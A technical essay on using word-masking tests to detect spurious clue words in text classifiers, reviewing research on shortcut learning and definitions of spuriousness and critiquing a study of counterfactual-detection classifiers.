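In a transformer, a word's contribution depends on the other words in the text. Each layer uses attention to recalculate the vector at every position. Attention compares a query from that position with a key from each position in the text, then uses the results to take a weighted average of information from those positions. After several layers, the vector for "longer" in "I wish the strap was longer" can contain information about "wish". Removing "wish" from the input can therefore change the vectors of all the other words.

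The result depends on whether the tester hides the word before or after the model mixes information between positions. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) compares deleting a word from the text with masking its position after BERT has processed the whole sentence. The late mask leaves traces of the word in other positions. The two methods agreed moderately on the intensity of the sentiment but only weakly on the probability of each class. Deletion also shifted the positions of later words, which may explain some of the disagreement.

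Hiding the word at the input does not necessarily remove its information either. BERT and RoBERTa learn through masked language modelling, predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling* that the vector for [MASK] starts with no information about its context and gains it from the other words layer by layer. A classifier built on such a network may therefore be able to infer much of what the tester has hidden. In "I [MASK] the strap was longer", for example, "wish" is a likely guess.

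A rough model of this treats the masked prediction as an average over the possible words v:

p(positive | masked text) ≈ Σ p(v | context) × p(positive | text with v).

Suppose the classifier gives the sentence a probability of 0.95 with "wish" and 0.20 with any other candidate, and the context makes "wish" 80% likely. The masked sentence then gets 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80. Masking "wish" lowers the probability by only 0.15, while changing it to another word would lower it by 0.75. A real classifier does not compute this sum explicitly, but the example shows how masking a word can have a small effect even when the classifier relies on it heavily.

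In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) masked one content word in each item of several benchmarks and asked Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with downloadable weights, to supply it. On tasks with two sentences, the model gave the exact word 43–70% of the time, mostly by copying it from the other sentence. When they masked only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the figure was 23–35%. Counting only exact matches understates what a classifier could recover, since a near-synonym may point to the same label. Because a model can copy a masked word from the other sentence, a test on sentence pairs should mask the clue word in both.

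### [MASK] in pretraining and fine-tuning

The [MASK] token appears in pretraining but normally not in fine-tuning. To reduce this mismatch, *BERT* (2018) replaces only 80% of the words selected for prediction with [MASK], swaps another 10% for random words, and leaves the last 10% unchanged. Changing these proportions had little effect on accuracy after fine-tuning, but that accuracy was measured on ordinary texts, not texts in which a tester had inserted [MASK].

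Meng and colleagues found a more lasting effect of the mismatch. They ran 5 million tokens of text through RoBERTa with and without [MASK] and found that the network uses some dimensions of its vectors only for that token, especially in the deeper layers. Ordinary fine-tuning texts do not activate those dimensions. A [MASK] in a test text could therefore influence the score in ways that fine-tuning could not have corrected.

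Masking can also hide an unusually large share of a sentence. BERT's pretraining selects 15% of tokens, but masking "I wish" hides a third of the words in "I wish the strap was longer". Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) found in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* that large BERT models did better after pretraining with 40% masked, and that even 80% preserved 95% of fine-tuning performance. Models can therefore learn useful representations from heavily masked text, but a classifier may still struggle to label a short sentence with a third of its words missing.

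Some newer models leave masked words out of the encoder, the part that represents the text and that developers later fine-tune. The encoder therefore never processes a [MASK] token during pretraining. Examples are MAE-LM, from Meng and colleagues, and CrossBERT, described in *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026). For these models, deleting a word while keeping the other words' original positions should be closer to pretraining than replacing it with [MASK].

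### Prompted language models

A developer can also classify texts by describing the task to a large language model, without training it on the dataset. Any link between a clue word and a label must then come from the model's earlier training, the instructions or the examples in the prompt. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* that models picked up artificial clues from only a handful of labelled examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights.

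Most of these models learn by predicting the next word, so they read "[MASK]" as ordinary text, not as the special token it is for BERT. It can still signal that something is missing, which deletion does not. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 language models a document and a copy with parts removed, and asked them to list the missing parts. The best model had an average F1 of 71.2%. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average. The researchers suggest that attention has difficulty with gaps because a deleted passage has no key for a query to match. A prompted classifier might therefore treat "[MASK] [MASK] the strap was longer" as having gaps to fill, but "the strap was longer" as a complete statement. Listing omissions is a different task from classification, so these results are mainly a reason to test both masking and deletion.

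Removing words can also push a prompted model towards one answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from MultiNLI items and found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of them, compared with 52% for the intact items. They measured the share of above-chance performance that remained,

R = 100 × (s_masked − c) / (s_original − c),

where c is the accuracy expected from guessing. R was only 22% on raw accuracy. It was 49% after they had subtracted each answer's average score across all the items, which removes a general preference for one answer. A large part of the apparent damage was thus a shift in the model's default answer, which has little to do with reliance on any particular noun.

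### Why networks might prefer clue words

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to use the simplest feature that predicts the label, even when more complex features are just as reliable. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) demonstrates this with data in which every feature predicts the label perfectly. Scrambling the complex features left the networks' performance perfect, while scrambling the simplest one reduced it to chance. These experiments resemble masking tests, except that the simplest feature is known in advance. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the field has no general, rigorous definition of a feature, so such studies have used partly artificial data.

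There is some evidence of the same tendency in language. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) reports that transformers trained on natural text learn relationships among a few words before relationships among many. A model needs only one word to associate "not" with contradiction, but it needs most of the words in both sentences to decide whether a negated sentence contradicts its premise.

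Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a model can extract it. They created data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a less reliable shortcut that was easier to extract. Linear models relied on the two features roughly as much as an ideal classifier would. Adding one nonlinear layer made models rely on the shortcut more than that, and deeper networks relied on it even more. The experiments used synthetic data and images, and linear models compare less favourably on text. A bag-of-words classifier may have no bias towards easy features, but it cannot represent a concept that depends on word order, so clue words may be the best evidence available to it.

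*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) describes average sensitivity, the expected change in a model's output when one token changes. Earlier work found that transformers learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time. A transformer may therefore react weakly to losing any single word, whether or not it is a clue.

### Does pretraining or size reduce reliance?

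One view is that pretraining gives a model better features to use. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites a finding by Lovering and colleagues that a feature's influence depends on how easily a model can extract it after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for it. If pretraining makes grammar and meaning easy to extract, a transformer should rely less on clue words than simpler classifiers do, and masking those words should reduce its performance less.

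Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) take the opposing view in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They argue that extra capacity lets a model exploit artefacts more efficiently, by using a shortcut for most of the training examples and memorising the few exceptions. On two image datasets, they found that making models larger could raise errors on minority groups, where the shortcut fails, while lowering average error. If they are right, masking a clue word should hurt larger models more on texts where the clue points to the right label, and correct more of their errors where it points to the wrong one.

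A small drop in performance when words are masked cannot settle the dispute, because a better pretrained model may also be better at inferring the masked word. This applies even when researchers mask the same words for all three kinds of classifier, as O'Neill and colleagues did with counterfactual statements. Most of the evidence on capacity therefore comes from texts in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

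In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained models on MultiNLI, where a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words is usually entailed. They tested the models on HANS, a dataset with many exceptions to this pattern. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not entail "The manager saw the tourists".

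| Model | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.1% |

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, but its developers pretrained it on about ten times as much text, so both size and pretraining seemed to help. However, the improvement depended on a small number of counterexamples in MultiNLI. When Tu and colleagues removed the non-entailments with the most word overlap, 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models fell to near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of examples at random did not cause a comparable drop. On a similar test for paraphrases, with harder exceptions, pretraining brought no consistent gain. Tu and colleagues concluded that pretrained models generalise better from rare counterexamples but do not overcome a shortcut without them. The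 same limit probably applies to a clue word that almost always accompanies one label, although word overlap is a different kind of clue.

Later studies conflict on the effect of model size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reports that larger pretrained models did better on the hardest group of MultiNLI examples. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that larger pretrained models generally helped only when the labels were suitably balanced in training, which may explain some of the conflicting results. Tang and colleagues found the opposite trend with prompted models. An artificial clue that pointed to the wrong label lowered a 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on film reviews by 20.6 points and a 1.3-billion-parameter version's by 5.8 points. The pattern was uneven, since a 2.7-billion-parameter version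 lost only 0.8 points.

In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 2 on texts with an artificial clue word, then reversed the clue's link with the labels. The effect of model size differed between datasets. The 13-billion-parameter model lost more macro-F1 than the 7-billion-parameter model on restaurant and business reviews (0.562 against 0.042), but less on a dataset of emotions (0.110 against 0.320).

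The kind of artefact may matter more than size. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used minimal edits to remove suspected clues from MultiNLI and measured how the predictions changed. Nine of ten clues affected BERT, but only six affected RoBERTa, which did not respond to three clues for contradiction that BERT used. RoBERTa did worse than BERT on a dataset of online comments where mentions of demographic groups are associated with toxicity, with accuracy of 55.7% against 59.0% on the hardest combination of group and label. Extra pretraining may help a model to interpret negation without weakening its association between a group's name and abuse.

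Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found little effect of size in two more recent models trained on the same data. With nouns deleted from MultiNLI, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 kept 68% of its above-chance performance and the 32-billion-parameter version kept 70%. They also collected new inference items that no model could have seen, some in MultiNLI's style and others without its best-known clues. They then deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which removed negation and other function words. All seven language models tested kept less of their above-chance performance on the MultiNLI-style items (42–59%) than on the items without those clues (62–74%). The same models were 93–98% accurate on the intact versions of the items without the clues, so they could do the task without the clues they used in the MultiNLI-style items.

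## What a fall in performance can and cannot prove

A model can use a clue word on one dataset and still be able to do the task without it, so a fall in accuracy when the word is masked does not by itself show that the model learned an artefact. To support that conclusion, the fall has to come from losing that particular word and not from damage to the text, which is what control runs test. The word also has to be a bad reason for the label. Researchers call a word spurious when it occurs with a label because of how the data were collected, and not because of the target concept.

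Judging whether a word is spurious requires knowledge of the task, because the masked score gives no information about this. Combining that judgment with the test result gives four cases, shown here for a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative.

| | Performance falls | Performance holds |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate clue word | "Terrible" was the only criticism in the review, so the model lost a good reason. | "Terrible" appeared beside "boring" and "a failure", which were enough without it. |
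| Spurious clue word | The surname "Seagal" had made a mild review look negative, so the model was using a shortcut. | The tester masked "Seagal" but left "Steven", and the model is still using the shortcut. |

In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a bag-of-words model on sentences from film reviews. "Seagal", the name of an actor in martial-arts films, had a larger weight than "failure", so deleting the actor's name would change the model's score more than deleting an actual criticism.

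People can usually agree on which words like these are spurious. Wang and Culotta's two annotators agreed on 96% of words and differed mainly over slang and abbreviations. Automating the judgement is harder. The researchers looked for pairs of sentences that were nearly identical except for one word, such as "it's refreshing to see a movie that" and "it's rare to see a movie that", and checked whether their labels differed. A program using such comparisons scored 0.66 to 0.82 at separating spurious from genuine words, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

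### A fall shows reliance

A masking test provides information that word counts do not, since a model may ignore even a strong association between a word and a label. In MultiNLI, pairs with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis are much more likely to be contradictions, with an odds ratio of 10.01. Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether BERT and RoBERTa relied on this pattern and could not confirm that either model did.

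Even when a masking test confirms that a model relies on a word, the model may be right to use it. A program that detects hate speech should depend on "women" in "I hate women", since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but it should not flag every sentence that mentions women. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to distinguish necessity from sufficiency. A word is necessary for a prediction if changing the word tends to change the prediction, and sufficient if keeping the word tends to preserve the prediction even when the rest of the sentence changes.

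Balkır and colleagues estimated both for six BERT classifiers. To measure necessity, they replaced the word, sometimes along with others, using a language model trained on inoffensive text, and counted how often the prediction changed. To measure sufficiency, they kept the word and replaced other parts of the sentence. One of the classifiers, trained on tweets labelled for hate, gave these results:

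| Word | Necessity | Sufficiency | Neutral or positive mentions flagged as hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "women" | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% |
| "Muslims" | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |

The classifier used "women" more or less as it should, but "Muslims" was nearly enough on its own to trigger a prediction of hate. A masking test would have made the two words look about equally important, because masking a word mostly measures how necessary it is to the prediction.

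A classifier can be faulty even if masking clue words lowers its performance only slightly. The classifier with the lowest necessity scores for the two words, 0.54 and 0.65, flagged 37% of hostile sentences about objects, including complaints about cauliflower. The one with the highest scores, 0.96 and 0.97, flagged none. The two learned from different datasets, one labelled for abuse in general and the other for hate, which explains part of the difference. Still, a tester who took a larger fall to mean a worse classifier would have ranked them in the wrong order on this kind of error.

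### Why performance can hold when a shortcut remains

When two clue words always occur together, masking only one of them may not change a classifier's prediction, even if the classifier relies on both. Suppose a bag-of-words model starts every review with a score of −2, adds 3 for "Steven" and 3 for "Seagal", and ignores all other words. A score above zero means "negative review". A review containing both names scores 4, and masking either name lowers the score to 1, so the prediction stays the same. Masking both lowers the score to −2 and changes the prediction.

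| Words hidden | Score | Probability of "negative" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.98 | Negative |
| "Steven" | 1 | 0.73 | Negative |
| "Seagal" | 1 | 0.73 | Negative |
| Both | −2 | 0.12 | Positive |

If a test set contains 100 such reviews, all of them negative, masking either word alone leaves accuracy at 100%, and masking both reduces it to zero. A tester who masked one word at a time would see no fall in accuracy, although the model relies only on the actor's name. The predicted probability does fall by 0.25 when either word is masked, which gives some sign of this reliance, but the two drops add up to much less than the 0.86 drop from masking both.

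Sometimes the probabilities do not change either. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes a small network whose output stops changing once its two inputs add up to more than 1. When both inputs are 1, switching off either one does not change the output. *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) reports the same problem in image classifiers. In a photograph of two zebras, the stripes of either animal support the label "zebra", so hiding one may not change the output. Removing the final layer, which turns scores into probabilities, did not always fix this.

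Masking "Steven" and "Seagal" together would expose the shortcut, and a first name and surname are an obvious pair to try. Other groups are harder to guess, and trying them all soon takes a lot of computation, since a list of 50 clue words contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

Writing style is a harder case because it may not depend on any short list of words. A model might recognise a news agency from 60 small habits of phrasing, each adding 0.05 to the score, for a total score of 3 and a probability of 0.95. Hiding one habit would leave the probability at 0.95 to two decimal places, and hiding ten would lower it only to 0.92. Ravuru and Srivastava name style and topic among the shortcuts their method cannot find, since it can test only patterns that a short piece of code can detect.

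A clue may also exist only as a combination of words. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis in SNLI. When the premise contained A, for example, B in the hypothesis meant entailment, D meant neutral and F meant contradiction. With the other premise codes, B, D and F were matched to the labels differently, so no code word by itself favoured any label. A model that sees both sentences can get every answer right from the codes, but each code word would score zero on PMI or any similar measure, so none would be on the list of words to mask.

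Feng and colleagues found a milder version in the real dataset. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis was 70.10% accurate on SNLI. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, so that noun resolved about 15% of the items the first classifier had missed. In one such item, the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying, and the added noun was "camera". The training data contained several premises about children smiling at cameras, paired with hypotheses in which a child cries. Feng and colleagues call this an artefact because the noun looks useless to a person. That seems right for "camera", but another of their examples pairs "train" with the hypothesis that a boy is playing with toys, and there the noun does offer a reasonable hint.

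A transformer may also infer a hidden word from its context, so stable performance after masking shows, at most, that the model does not depend heavily on the particular words hidden. It is poor evidence that the model has learned the target concept.

### Should any single word predict the label?

So far the distinction between legitimate and spurious words has rested on common sense. Gardner and colleagues propose a much stricter rule for tasks that are meant to test language understanding. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, carries any information about the label. With two labels, this means

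p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every word xᵢ.

Under this rule, even "amazing" should not predict a positive review. A competent reader knows that the word can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and works out the sentiment from how the words combine. Gardner and colleagues treat the usual link between "amazing" and praise as a fact about how often reviewers use the word in certain ways. They accept that a developer who only wants an accurate sentiment classifier should exploit that link, but they object to counting the resulting accuracy as evidence of understanding.

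They also offer a simple model of how real datasets depart from the rule. Imagine an annotator who starts from perfectly balanced examples but, on meeting a negative review that contains "amazing", throws it away with probability r and draws another. The share of "amazing" reviews that are positive is then

p(positive | amazing) = 1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0 the share is 0.5, and with r = 0.5 it is 0.67. Collecting more examples in the same way makes the imbalance easier to detect but does not bring the share back to 0.5. If r is only 0.1, the share is 0.526, which would pass the corrected significance threshold described earlier after roughly 9,000 occurrences. In a large enough dataset, even very slight habits produce statistically significant clue words, so significance alone is a weak reason to suspect a serious shortcut.

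Gardner and colleagues allow some exceptions. One of their examples comes from the task of deciding whether a phrase belongs with a verb, as in "ate spaghetti with forks", or with a noun, as in "ate spaghetti with meatballs". After the verb "have", a phrase beginning with "of" almost never belongs with the verb. They do not count this association as an artefact, because it follows from English grammar.

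### The dispute over balancing

If single words should not predict labels, one remedy is to balance the dataset by adding or removing examples until they do not. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this cannot remove every spurious association. Their example has four training texts:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
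| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so the set satisfies the competency rule. A model can still classify all four texts correctly by memorising the pairs. It would label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and it would have no basis for labelling "good" alone. Balancing pairs of words as well would prevent this, but a model could then memorise groups of three, and so on. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the dataset contains nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing would remove all the spurious associations and keep enough of the useful ones.

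Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that completely balancing a dataset is desirable. Much of what people understand from a text depends on default assumptions, for instance that someone who receives a gift is pleased. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a reader without them would struggle whenever the text leaves something out. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they want models to unlearn.

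Their position on defaults is not entirely settled, since they also recommend that models decline to answer when the context is insufficient. They tested a RoBERTa classifier on a sentence in which a writer says that, to their "great surprise", a film was different from what they had expected. A reader cannot tell from the sentence whether the surprise was pleasant, but the model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence. Three attribution methods each placed "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. This is only one sentence, but it is a good example of a default prediction that should have had lower confidence.

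Gardner and colleagues have some evidence that balance helps in practice. Earlier researchers selected a subset of SNLI items that were ambiguous for a model, and models trained on this subset generalised better than models trained on the full dataset. In a balanced sample of the subset, far fewer words had a significant association with a label than in a random sample of the same size. The selected items probably differ in other ways too, so the improvement need not come from the weaker associations. Schwartz and Stanovsky object to treating the removal of all such associations as the goal, but they do not deny that balancing can improve generalisation.

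### Informative words and words that change the label

Eisenstein (2022) objects in *Informativeness and Invariance* that the competency rule treats very different words alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise in "the pizza was amazing". We can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult are much harder to imagine. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment the same, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

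Eisenstein separates two questions that this example brings together. A word is informative if it helps to predict the label. The label is invariant to the word if changing the word, with everything else fixed, would not change the correct label. Neither property settles the other:

- If 80% of pizza reviews and 20% of sushi reviews are positive, the name of the food is highly informative, but the label is invariant to it.
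- In the four training texts above, "not" is uninformative because it occurs once with each label. The label is not invariant to it, since replacing "not" with "very" reverses the label every time.

In the second case, a model that interpreted all four texts correctly would have to guess if the tester hid "good" in "not good". So even on data that satisfies the competency rule, masking a word can lower performance because the model was correctly combining it with its neighbour. An association score would not pick out "good" in such a dataset, but it would in ordinary reviews, where the word is informative.

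Eisenstein suggests concentrating on words that help predict the label even though changing them would not change the correct label. Counting words can show only that a word predicts the label. To establish that the correct label doesn't depend on the word, someone has to decide what should determine the label, which is why Eisenstein argues that any meaningful definition of a spurious word requires knowledge of the task.

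### Necessary but not sufficient

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that many features researchers call spurious are necessary for the right answer. They apply necessity and sufficiency to the true label, whereas Balkır and colleagues apply them to a model's predictions. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that replacing a word with another suitable one would change the true label. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the word to a text that lacks it and has a different label would change that label to the one in question.

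"Spielberg" is irrelevant to positive sentiment because its probability of necessity (PN) and probability of sufficiency (PS) are both low. "Not" can have a high PN. For example, if the premise says that a sum will compound over time, "The differential will not grow" contradicts it, but a reader couldn't tell that with "not" masked. The PS of "not" is still low in general, because many sentences containing it don't contradict the premise. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, and concede that this makes almost every word in a language somewhat spurious.

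PN roughly indicates how far a perfect classifier's performance should fall. If replacing a word changes the true label in 60% of the texts that have that word and label, a perfect classifier scored against the old labels would lose 60 percentage points on those texts. Only a fall well beyond that would suggest that a classifier relies too much on the word. Estimating PN is expensive, however, because people have to relabel the altered texts.

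Joshi and colleagues recommend testing whether a model treats a necessary word as sufficient. The test keeps the word and changes its context, but the new context can also affect accuracy. They tested RoBERTa-large on pairs in which the hypothesis repeats the premise's words but does not follow from it. Its accuracy was 56.2% on HANS, the set of exceptions described earlier, and 93.6% on similar pairs from MultiNLI. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as certain passives, so a low score there can reflect unfamiliarity with them as well as reliance on repeated words.

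Joshi and colleagues also tried to erase features from a trained model's internal representations. Accuracy on the hardest group of examples fell sharply when they erased information about word overlap, but didn't change significantly when they erased an irrelevant "!!" that they had added to the data. Word overlap is a relation between two sentences, not a clue word, but the difference in results supports their view that a model cannot simply discard a necessary feature.

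### Choosing which words to mask

The four positions would lead a tester to different choices.

| Position | What to test | How to read a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues | Any word with a significant association, including "amazing" | The model uses the word, perhaps without regard to context |
| Eisenstein | Informative words that should not affect the label, such as "pizza" | The model relies on an association that may not hold elsewhere |
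| Joshi and colleagues | Irrelevant words by masking; necessary words by changing their context | A fault for "Spielberg", but expected for "not" |
| Schwartz and Stanovsky | Combinations as well as single words | The model may have lost a useful default |

Masking is most informative for words like "pizza" and "Spielberg", which Eisenstein and Joshi and colleagues agree are irrelevant to the label. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this kind of check an invariance test, because it changes something that should not affect the answer. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse the true label. Masking "not" and keeping the old label is neither, so the result is hard to interpret. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) avoids this problem when testing AI judges that look for the error in a record of another system's work. It moves a clue and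 leaves the error in place, so the correct answer stays the same and any change in the judge's answer comes from the clue.

Later work has not settled on one definition of a spurious correlation. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that used a formal causal definition. Far more papers called a correlation spurious because it would not generalise (126), was irrelevant to the task (104), could cause harm (80) or was not something a person would use (53), and some gave several of these reasons. Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation counts as spurious depends largely on what the developer wants the model to do.

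These reasons can conflict. In the Reddit posts described earlier, "anxiety" is relevant to the task but may not generalise. The same fall in performance after masking it could therefore be acceptable in a tool that sorts forum posts by topic but a serious defect in one meant to find people who need help.

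## Masking tests on datasets collected by keyword

Judging whether a clue word is a good reason for a label is hardest when the dataset's builders used that word to find the texts. For example, only about 1–2% of randomly chosen sentences are counterfactual statements, so collecting a thousand of them requires searching for phrases such as "I wish". A classifier trained on the results may learn to recognize the search phrases instead of the meaning, and testing it on texts from the same search will not show whether it misses counterfactuals phrased in other ways.

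Labelling texts by forum carries a greater risk than collecting them by keyword. A keyword search only selects the texts that people will label, whereas a forum label depends entirely on where the text was posted. A classifier that could recognise the forum in any way would get every label right.

### How a phrase list shaped the counterfactual dataset

O'Neill and colleagues drew their sentences from a public collection of over 130 million Amazon reviews. They compiled lists of 29 English, 27 German and 70 Japanese phrases and searched for sentences that contained at least one of them. Professional linguists then decided whether each sentence was counterfactual. Two linguists agreed on at least 90% of the sentences, and a third settled the rest.

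The phrases follow a definition that lists six grammatical types of counterfactual. One type is a clause after "wish" or "should", as in "I wish I had been richer". Many clue words in this dataset are therefore part of the target concept. Others are common words that only occasionally appear in a counterfactual, as selected English counts show.

| Phrase | Counterfactual sentences | Other sentences |
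|---|---|---|
| "wish" | 305 | 81 |
| "would have" | 281 | 114 |
| "should have" | 106 | 19 |
| "would be" | 100 | 389 |
| "without" | 25 | 571 |
| "doesn't" | 11 | 569 |

All 5,023 sentences in the basic English set contain a listed phrase, so the presence of one gives no information about the label, but knowing which phrase it is helps a great deal. For eight of the 29 phrases, most sentences containing the phrase are counterfactual. The published counts imply that a keyword scan for those eight would label at least 88% of the sentences correctly, compared with 81% for the majority baseline. The exact figure is uncertain because some sentences contain several phrases. It also slightly overstates the scan's accuracy, because the eight phrases were chosen using the same sentences.

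The German clue words are stronger. "Hätte", roughly "would have", occurs in 1,804 counterfactual sentences and only 11 others, mostly because German uses such verb forms to mark events as unreal. The Japanese phrases are much weaker. The most common one, which means "I think", occurs in 84 counterfactual sentences and 1,556 others.

O'Neill and colleagues worried that the English list would miss some kinds of counterfactual, so they collected 4,977 more sentences without any listed phrase. To keep the topics similar, they grouped the original sentences into 100 clusters and chose new sentences close to the centre of each. Only 76 of the new sentences turned out to be counterfactual. In the extended set of 10,000, 19.0% of the sentences with a listed phrase are counterfactual, compared with 1.5% of those without one (an odds ratio of about 15). As the researchers had anticipated, adding the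 new sentences made the presence of any listed phrase a clue to the label.

### Nine classifiers with and without the clue words

O'Neill and colleagues trained nine classifiers on each dataset twice, once on the original sentences and once with the listed phrases masked. Three were transformers pretrained on about 100 languages: multilingual BERT (mBERT), XLM and XLM-RoBERTa. The other six combined each of two kinds of features with each of three learning algorithms. The bag-of-words features covered single words and adjacent pairs, weighted by TF-IDF and compressed into 600 numbers. The embedding features were averages of fixed word vectors. The algorithms were a support vector machine (SVM), which fits a boundary between the classes; a decision tree; and a random forest of 20 decision trees.

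Only 9.5% of the Japanese sentences are counterfactual, compared with 69.1% of the German ones, so accuracy is a poor basis for comparing languages. The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP and TN are the numbers of correct positive and negative predictions, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. Each cell below gives the MCC without masking, then with it.

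| Classifier | English | English, extended | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.68 | 0.49 → 0.48 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.76 → 0.68 | 0.80 → 0.59 | 0.38 → 0.42 |
| XLM | 0.76 → 0.71 | 0.70 → 0.64 | 0.79 → 0.67 | 0.47 → 0.47 |
| Bag-of-words, SVM | 0.74 → 0.50 | 0.70 → 0.44 | 0.76 → 0.47 | 0.58 → 0.58 |
| Bag-of-words, tree | 0.64 → 0.36 | 0.58 → 0.28 | 0.70 → 0.37 | 0.48 → 0.43 |
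| Bag-of-words, forest | 0.40 → 0.16 | 0.34 → 0.11 | 0.60 → 0.20 | 0.11 → 0.14 |
| Embedding, SVM | 0.56 → 0.42 | 0.49 → 0.32 | 0.67 → 0.40 | 0.49 → 0.49 |
| Embedding, tree | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.37 → 0.25 | 0.56 → 0.28 | 0.40 → 0.42 |
| Embedding, forest | 0.26 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.08 | 0.39 → 0.17 | 0.14 → 0.16 |

On the basic English set, masking lowered the MCC by an average of 0.25 for the bag-of-words classifiers, 0.11 for the embedding classifiers and 0.02 for the transformers. The drops were larger in German (0.34, 0.26 and 0.15) but followed the same order. In Japanese, where the phrases are poor clues, the averages barely changed.

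O'Neill and colleagues write that masking hurt every classifier on every dataset, but their results contain eight exceptions out of 36, seven of them in Japanese. The eighth, mBERT's gain in MCC on the basic English set, is doubtful because they also report that masking lowered its precision (0.71 to 0.68) and recall (0.93 to 0.87), which should have lowered its MCC as well.

They suggest that word embeddings represent counterfactuals more robustly than bag-of-words features do, because masking lowered the embedding classifiers' scores less. But the embedding classifiers started with lower scores. Even after masking, the bag-of-words SVM had a higher MCC than the embedding SVM in all four datasets. In German, the two kept almost the same share of their original scores, 62% and 60%.

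### Are the transformers robust to the selection bias?

The paper's main conclusion is that transformers are robust to the bias introduced by the phrase search. The results show that a transformer can learn to recognise most of these counterfactuals without the listed phrases. However, each masked score comes from a new model trained on masked text, so the scores do not measure how much an ordinary transformer relies on the phrases when they are visible.

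The paper is also unclear about whether the researchers masked the test sentences. They argue that a model that had memorised the phrases should do worse when trained without masking, because the test data would not contain what it had memorised. This holds only if the test sentences were masked, since unmasked ones would contain phrases from the same list as the training sentences, and memorising those phrases would help.

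The researchers also used different masking methods for different classifiers. They deleted the phrases for bag-of-words and embedding classifiers, but for transformers they replaced them with the padding token, a filler that normally brings short texts up to a standard length. If a transformer could detect this filler in the middle of a sentence, it could use it as a clue in the extended English set, where sentences with a listed phrase are much more likely to be counterfactual than sentences without one. The transformers may therefore have had an advantage unrelated to their understanding of context.

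The tests had no random-masking control, so damage to the sentences could explain part of each drop. This matters most in German. In a sentence such as "Ich hätte es gekauft" ("I would have bought it"), masking "hätte" removes the only sign that the purchase did not happen. The remaining words fit "Ich habe es gekauft" ("I bought it") equally well, so a human reader would also have to guess.

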